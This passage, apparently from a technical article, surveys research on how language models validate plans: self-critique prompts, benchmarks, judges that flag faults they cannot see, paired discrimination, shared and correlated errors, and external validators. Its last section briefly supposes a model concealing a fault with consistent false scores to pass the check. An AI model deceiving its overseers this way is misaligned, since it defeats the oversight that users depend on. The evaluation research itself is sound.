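Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got far better results by changing what the model has to do before it gives a verdict. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* uses a similar loop, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The prompt includes the rules of the problem and tells the model to look up each action's preconditions, verify that they hold, apply the action and write down the resulting state. The model then calls the plan correct, calls it wrong or reports that it doesn't reach the goal.

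On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With an external validator, success was 91.5%, so the model's own verdicts helped nearly as much. On the disguised version, success rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the validator.

The instructions mattered a great deal. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed them one after another:

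| Judging prompt | Success before judging | Success after up to ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with examples, majority of five verdicts | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| Full prompt, one verdict, no examples | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Also without the rules of the problem | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three instructions for each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% |

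The last prompt still had the model reason before its verdict, but the gain almost disappeared, apparently because the model accepted wrong plans. It ended with 425 wrong plans and must have accepted most of them, because it used only about 3,400 calls for all 1,000 problems. Each problem needs at least two calls, one for a plan and one for a verdict, and a problem that runs to the limit needs about 22.

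False acceptance was also the most common error with the fuller prompts, and false rejection was very rare. GPT-4 had made the opposite error in graph colouring. A developer therefore can't assume that a model tends to make the same kind of error on every task.

A verdict obtained this way includes a new judgement of every action. If it contradicts the earlier step scores, the model may have judged a single action differently rather than detected a problem with how the actions fit together. The written states show which happened.

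### Plan validation in newer models

In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a test for judging plans across 13 planning domains. They took valid plans and either replaced an action with a badly formed one, put in an action that was impossible at that point and ended the sequence there, or replaced the end of the plan with random but possible actions that missed the goal. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to identify which of these faults, if any, the plan has.

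| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 63% |

The models in the table date from 2024, and the prompts contained two worked examples. Without the examples, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, got 71% on the four-option questions. Validation was among the hardest of the benchmark's seven tasks. The gap between o1-preview's two scores shows that a model can often tell that a plan is flawed without identifying the flaw.

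A harder version of the benchmark replaces these formats with open questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answered 93.1% of the benchmark's 130 validation questions correctly after reasoning, and 96.2% with an added memory. Validation was the model's best result among the six tasks reported for it. It scored 6.9% on questions about which actions can never become possible.

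Huang and colleagues explain the contrast with a statistical model of the results that separates two abilities. The first, working out what an action requires and changes, improves with larger language models and longer reasoning, and validation depends mainly on it. The second, surveying everything that could happen from a given state, hardly improves. They tested only open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may well do better on both.

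When Qwen3.5-27B had to write code that explored the possible states, its validation score fell to 55.4%. Across the tasks, most failures of this method came from errors in the model's own programs. This external validator was only as reliable as its formal description, which the model under test had written.

A model's verdict can also be less accurate than its internal activations would allow. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. On average, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. These averages cover several kinds of question and include very small models, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a large model's verdict on a plan is.

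A good validation score may not carry over to working agents. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in which a second call to the same model reviews every proposed action and the final claim that the goal has been reached. The two kinds of review are close to step scores and a whole-plan verdict from one model, but the system uses them only to block proposals and never compares them.

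| Model | Solved without the reviewer | Solved with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |

An impossible action ended the attempt immediately. This happened in 66% of attempts on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it, so the reviewer let nearly all fatal mistakes through. Its rejections also used up the agent's limited calls, and 15% of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without the reviewer. The reviewer had only the information the agent already had and couldn't inspect the current state.

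Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. Across all prompting methods and agents, the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 attempts. Any plan for an unsolvable task is invalid, so a judge that also fails to recognise unsolvable tasks will wrongly accept plans for them. However, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning, and they measured how well those models plan, not how well they judge a finished plan.

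### A judge that flags faults it cannot see

A judge can seem to detect faults even when it has no information about them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated customer support desk, where a scripted agent handles refund requests by a fixed procedure. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case on, and replies.

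The script never makes a mistake, so its runs are correct by construction. A program then planted a single fault in some of them and replayed the remaining actions. The result was 400 runs, of which 100 were clean and 300 had a fault, with 50 faults of each of six types:

| Fault | Does the reply to the customer change? |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order again instead of reading the policy | No |
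| Requesting the policy for an invented product code | No |
| Refunding without checking eligibility | No |
| Refunding the wrong amount | No |
| Stopping early | Yes, it becomes a holding message |
| Adding an invented promise | Yes, it gains a sentence |

One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, received only the customer's request and the final reply. For the first four fault types, this input was the same as in the clean version of the run, yet the judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, depending on the type.

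The whole-plan verdict flagged certain kinds of case even when the run was clean. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 cases where the customer had already received a refund, but none of the other 50. Faults that can only occur when a refund is due therefore had the highest detection rates.

To correct for this, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Let $f$ be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't, $x_i$ a faulty run and $x_i^0$ its clean version. The *paired discrimination* over $N$ pairs is the average difference:

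$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i) - f(x_i^0)\right)$$

A perfect judge has a paired discrimination of 1, and a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the fault scores 0 on average. The reply-only judge flagged half of the runs with an invented promise and 34% of the same runs without it, a difference of 0.16.

The same model did very differently when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one:

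| Runs | Flagged from the reply only | Paired discrimination | Flagged when checking each step | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four faults that leave the reply unchanged | 34–76% by type | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stopping early | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Clean runs | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. But it rarely checked the reply against what had happened. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the agent had never looked at a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave a confidence of 0.92. Most of the false replies it did catch contained the same invented apology with a voucher, which it caught all eight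 times. It caught the other three promises in one of 42 cases.

A whole-plan question could have the same gap. If a model writes a plan and then adds "you will be outside with the keys by noon", a judge that carefully checks the actions may still miss that nothing in the plan supports "by noon". Asking the judge separately about such claims would address this directly, though Mohammadi didn't test that.

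An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also told to check each step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was about zero, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones. It still named the step with the planted fault in 222 of its 297 correct detections.

Taking the majority of three verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter step checker tripled the computation but did not measurably improve the results. When the checker missed an invented promise, it usually did so in all three verdicts.

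### Whether seeing the steps is enough

The two 14-billion-parameter judges differed in both their input and their instructions. In a follow-up, Mohammadi tested all four combinations to separate the two effects. A judge that received every step but had instructions to assess only the reply scored 0.69 on the faults that left the reply unchanged, compared with 1.00 for the judge that checked each step. It caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 wrong lookups. A judge that had instructions to check each step but received only the reply couldn't detect any of these faults.

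The follow-up used a newer version of the software that serves the model. With the same prompt, the reply-only judge flagged 20–26% of the faults it couldn't see, down from 34–76%, but its paired discrimination was zero both times. Someone who looked only at the detection rates would have concluded that the judge had become much worse at finding faults.

### Measuring a forward-backward check with pairs

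A developer can evaluate a forward-backward check in the same way. The developer first collects valid plans, confirmed by an external validator or a person, and makes a faulty copy of each by changing one thing. "Get keys, unlock door, leave" could become the plan with the detour to the hook. The validator should confirm that each copy is invalid, because some changes are harmless. The developer then runs the full check on both versions and counts how often it reports a contradiction.

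Suppose the check flags 70 of 100 faulty plans and 20 of their 100 correct versions. Its paired discrimination is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If the model approved every action and rejected every plan, the check would flag all 200 plans and score 0. Doing the same calculation for the whole-plan verdict alone would show whether the step scores improve discrimination.

A verdict's score is 1 minus its false acceptance rate minus its false rejection rate, both measured on the paired plans. The differences in GPT-4's rejection rates follow the same formula, but the right and wrong answers there weren't paired, so some of the difference could come from the problems themselves. Pairing removes that uncertainty because each faulty plan has the same starting state and goal as its correct version.

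The score treats both errors as equally bad, so a developer should also report them separately. False alarms matter especially when most plans are valid. The step-checking judge raised none on 100 clean runs, but with so few runs its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of its alarms would be correct. With no alarms on 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate would fall to about 0.4%.

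Planted faults can also be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 support-desk cases itself, and a program that checked the rules and the outcome found faults in 13 of them. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the other 47. In all seven faulty runs that the step-checking judge missed, the model had stopped after looking up the order and replied as if the case were settled. None of the planted faults were of this kind. To include such cases, a developer can collect plans that failed in use and have someone repair each one, so that each faulty plan is paired with a correct version.

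## Errors on which both judgements agree

A forward-backward check reacts only to contradictions. If the same mistake shapes the step scores and the whole-plan verdict, the two agree and the plan passes. For the person behind the locked door, this can happen in at least three ways:

| Source of the error | Example | Plan that passes |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about an action | The model treats the door as one that unlocks from the inside without a key | Unlock door, get keys, leave |
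| Misread goal | The user wants the car keys, but the model takes "the keys" to mean the house keys | Get house keys, unlock door, leave |
| Missing fact | A bolt also holds the door shut, but the prompt doesn't mention it | Get keys, unlock door, leave |

In each case the model can approve every action and the whole plan without contradicting itself. A shared error can also cause the model to reject a valid plan. If it misjudges the key as not fitting the lock, it will reject both the unlocking and the plan, and the check will again miss the error.

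### An appliance that nobody plugs in

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, found a case in which a model's mistakes were consistent with one another. They had 18 models write the preconditions and effects of actions in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. A conventional planning program then used those definitions to search for a plan.

In the simulator, an appliance must be plugged in before anyone can switch it on. GPT-4o left this precondition out. It also defined plugging in too narrowly, so that the action worked only on objects listed as having a plug. The true definition also covers objects listed as having a switch. For one task, Li and colleagues compared three combinations:

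| Definition of plugging in | Definitions of walking and switching on | Does the planner find a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes |
| GPT-4o's | GPT-4o's | Yes |
| GPT-4o's | True | No |

Under GPT-4o's definitions, the planner never has to plug the appliance in, so the faulty definition of plugging in has no effect. If the precondition for switching on is corrected, the planner has to plug the appliance in, but GPT-4o's definition of that action doesn't allow it. A plan to walk over and switch on the unplugged appliance would satisfy GPT-4o's definitions but fail under the true ones.

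Li and colleagues didn't collect step scores or verdicts. In a forward-backward check, a model that overlooks the plug would probably rate switching the appliance on as possible and then conclude that it is on.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's action definitions led to a plan in VirtualHome 92% of the time, the highest rate of the 18 models, but 13 of the others wrote more accurate definitions. On tasks about the states of objects, Gemini's definitions contained only 12% of the true preconditions and effects, yet the planner found a plan 94% of the time. Leaving out preconditions makes planning easier, so success under a model's own definitions is poor evidence that they are right.

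The models also misread goals. For the task "serve a meal", every model gave the goal as chicken on the table, but the simulator required the chicken to be on a plate. Li and colleagues attribute this to everyday speech, in which people usually say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate. A model that judged the whole plan by the same reading would approve a plan that never puts the chicken on a plate.

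Omissions like these are hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test in which models looked for omissions, contradictions and fabrications planted in chains of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest to find for every model and for human readers.

### What shared errors do to an accepted plan

Suppose a model writes 1,000 plans, of which 700 are valid, and when it judges whole plans it accepts 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. It then accepts 630 valid plans and 60 invalid ones, so about 91% of the accepted plans (630 of 690) are valid.

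Now suppose that half of the 300 invalid plans rest on a shared error, and that the verdict accepts 90% of those. It then accepts 135 of them, along with 30 of the other 150 invalid plans. Of the 795 plans it accepts in total, only 630 (79%) are valid.

In general, let $v$ be the share of plans that are valid and $a$ the share of those that the verdict accepts. Let $s$ be the share of invalid plans with a shared error, $b$ the acceptance rate for those, and $f$ the acceptance rate for other invalid plans. Then:

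$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{v\,a}{v\,a + (1-v)\,\big[s\,b + (1-s)\,f\big]}$$

The table keeps 70% of plans valid and both 90% acceptance rates, and varies the other two numbers:

| Invalid plans with a shared error | Accepted plans that are valid, if the verdict accepts 20% of other invalid plans | The same, if it accepts none of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 100% |
| A quarter | 85% | 90% |
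| Half | 79% | 82% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

When half the invalid plans rest on an error that both judgements share, a verdict that catches every other fault raises the figure only from 79% to 82%. In the last row, the verdict accepts valid and invalid plans equally often, so its approval is no evidence that a plan is valid. Training a model to make the two judgements agree can bring it closer to this case by removing contradictions faster than errors.

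*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that a similar limit applies when one model answers and another checks. Errors that the checker can't detect would set a minimum for the error rate that users experience, and the paper predicts a higher minimum when the two models come from the same family.

Tests with planted faults can miss this floor because the program that plants them doesn't reproduce the model's own mistaken assumptions. In the example, such a test could produce the 20% and the estimate of 91% when the true figure is 79%.

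### More consistent models can repeat more mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to see whether it is sensible to choose the model that contradicts itself least. Each model first produced something meant to have a required property, then judged in a second call whether it did.

In one test, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. In another, it had to give an example of a concept, list true attributes of the example, and then judge whether the example had them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then rejected its own description.

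There were 12 such tests and 3,951 test instances, covering 491 concepts. Since some tests are easier to pass by luck, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the agreement rate $C$ for the rate $p$ expected by chance:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

On a yes-or-no test, where $p$ is 0.5, a model that agrees with itself 80% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.

They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, greater consistency went with more repeated mistakes, even after they accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. Their estimate implies that a consistency score 0.1 higher goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

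The pattern held across models, but within a single model, consistency on a particular concept didn't predict whether the model made more mistakes on that concept. With only ten models, other differences between them could explain the result. Mancoridis and Hitzig also couldn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

Much of the association came from one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges the explanation. A related medical mistake is to give broadly sound advice about how urgently a patient needs care but omit the safety warnings. This resembles the missing plug, since what the model has written is acceptable but incomplete.

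Bottman and colleagues found the opposite pattern for another kind of agreement. Models whose direct answers matched the answers they built from sub-questions were more accurate. This is probably because those models had to reach the same answer in two ways, whereas a model reviewing its own output can agree just by approving it. If so, this is another reason to ask where the keys end up instead of whether the plan works.

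### Models are lenient towards their own errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models favour their own mistakes. Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model wrote them.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after Jin and colleagues adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing. At those odds, a model that accepts 50% of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

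Afoud and Wu (2026) argue in *VReAct* that this kind of judge is weakest where it is most needed, because it shares the blind spots of the agent it reviews. Their pilot study can't confirm this, because none of its 47 runs produced a confidently wrong answer for the judge to assess. The runs covered five questions and used a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model in every role.

The pilot's judge made the opposite mistake. It rejected all five plans it reviewed, usually on the grounds that a plan couldn't guarantee what a search would find, which is true of any plan. In informal runs with two larger models, the judge rejected some fluent but unsupported answers that simple programmed checks had passed. So using the same model for both judgements doesn't mean they share every error.

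### Making the second judgement more independent

A developer can change the context, the question, the model or the kind of checker. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that automated feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. The options differ in how much the second judgement still has in common with the first:

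| Source of the second judgement | What it still shares with the first | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | The model's beliefs and the facts in the prompt | Sending the task and plan again |
| Same model, different question | The model's beliefs, although the question may bring up an overlooked fact | More calls, and choosing the question |
| Another model | Common misconceptions and the facts in the prompt | Access to a second model, and new kinds of false alarm |
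| External validator | Any mistake in the formal description of the problem | Writing and checking that description |

None of the first three can supply the fact about the bolt on the door. An external validator can, but only if somebody includes the bolt in its description or the plan is tried on the real door.

#### A fresh context

Hiding the earlier scores and reasoning keeps the model from copying them. This should help most with mistakes the model can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure was 41.4%. Inserting a word that signals a change of mind reduced this failure rate by 89% on average, so the models often had the knowledge they needed.

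A fresh context does not correct a mistaken belief, however. In the study by Jin and colleagues, models judging their own answers in fresh contexts still accepted 71% of the wrong ones.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also found little benefit from having a model review its work in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The model's reviews had an F1 score of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The fresh session also hid the original request, which may have affected the result. The two kinds of review mostly found the same errors.

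#### A different question

Rewording a question is unlikely to help if the model can answer it from the same mistaken belief. Jin and colleagues had models solve each problem again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time.

Asking a narrower question worked better. When the two answers differed, the model first identified a visual detail that would decide between them. It then examined the image for that detail in a new call that included neither answer, and the result determined whether the original answer stood. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but overturned 12% of the right ones. The method can't catch an error that the model makes both times, because it is used only when the answers differ.

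For the unplugged appliance, a developer could ask, "Is the lamp plugged in when the person presses the switch?" A model that omitted the plug from its definition may well give the right answer when asked whether lamps need electricity. Hu and colleagues found that most errors in two small models' solutions involved facts the models got right when asked separately. But the developer has to know which fact to ask about. The developer could have the model list what each action requires before giving it the plan, although the list could omit the same fact.

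#### Another model

Another model may not share the first one's mistaken belief. In Song's study, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the items where both could be compared, they found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

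The study is weak evidence about shared errors because Claude planted the errors on instruction rather than making them unknowingly. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output.

About 9% of the other models' false alarms apparently came from gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these cases, the model treated a real tool or feature as non-existent. A reviewer whose knowledge is older than the planner's could reject a valid plan for the same reason.

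Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Song notes that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random from four-option questions would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may grow as models improve. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

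*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If $n$ forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho}$$

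Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. These figures don't apply directly to plans, but they suggest that a second model's approval adds less than it seems to. For the meal without a plate, asking any of the other 17 models would have added nothing.

#### An external validator

An external validator can catch an error that both judgements share because it doesn't rely on the model's beliefs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and external critics test them. If a critic finds a fault, its feedback goes into the next prompt. The system releases a plan only when every critic accepts it. If the critics are sound, no invalid plan gets through, although the model may never produce a valid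 one. This matches what Stechly and colleagues found when they replaced GPT-4's own verdicts with a sound validator.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four kinds of scheduling problem, with up to ten rounds per problem. The table shows how many problems each model solved without and with the critics:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
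|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel plans | 8% | 24% | 4% | 25% |
| Trips through several cities | 3% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Meetings with friends | 49% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56% | 83% | 73% | 89% |

For about three quarters of the detailed travel requests, the system had no acceptable plan after ten rounds. No plan may still be better for a user than a faulty one, especially one that would make them miss a flight. The critics used the benchmarks' evaluation code, so "correct" means that a plan met the conditions in that code. If a benchmark's developers forgot a condition, neither the critics nor the final score would detect a plan that violated it.

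Someone also has to write the validator. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can draft the description of the actions if people check and correct it. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write critics, which worked as well as the existing ones after minor code repairs. The appliance case shows why checking is necessary. The planner was a conventional program, but it still accepted GPT-4o's mistake because GPT-4o had written the definitions.

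*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) objects that external tools add considerable development and computing costs. It reports that better prompting alone can surpass earlier results, including some that relied on external verifiers. That is a good reason to improve the prompt first. But a higher success rate doesn't show whether a particular plan is valid, and the remaining failures may be the ones the model can't recognise.

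A developer without a full validator can still write checks for individual faults. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, simple programmed checks led to eight corrections without extra calls to check the work, while the model judges led to one. The judges' correction concerned a placeholder submitted as an answer, which Afoud and Wu could then detect with three lines of code.

Such checks catch only the errors that somebody has anticipated. One plan in the pilot looked up a person and then searched for the explorer of that person's east coast. Every step passed because each result was of the type that the step was meant to return. A check on the inputs would have exposed the mistake, because the second step needed a region and received a person.

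### Sincere answers and bad goals

The forward-backward check also depends on the model answering sincerely. A model that concealed a fault could give every action a high score and the plan a matching verdict, and comparing them would not reveal the fault. The check also doesn't test whether the goal is a good one. For example, "get keys, unlock door, leave" is a valid plan for stealing someone else's keys.
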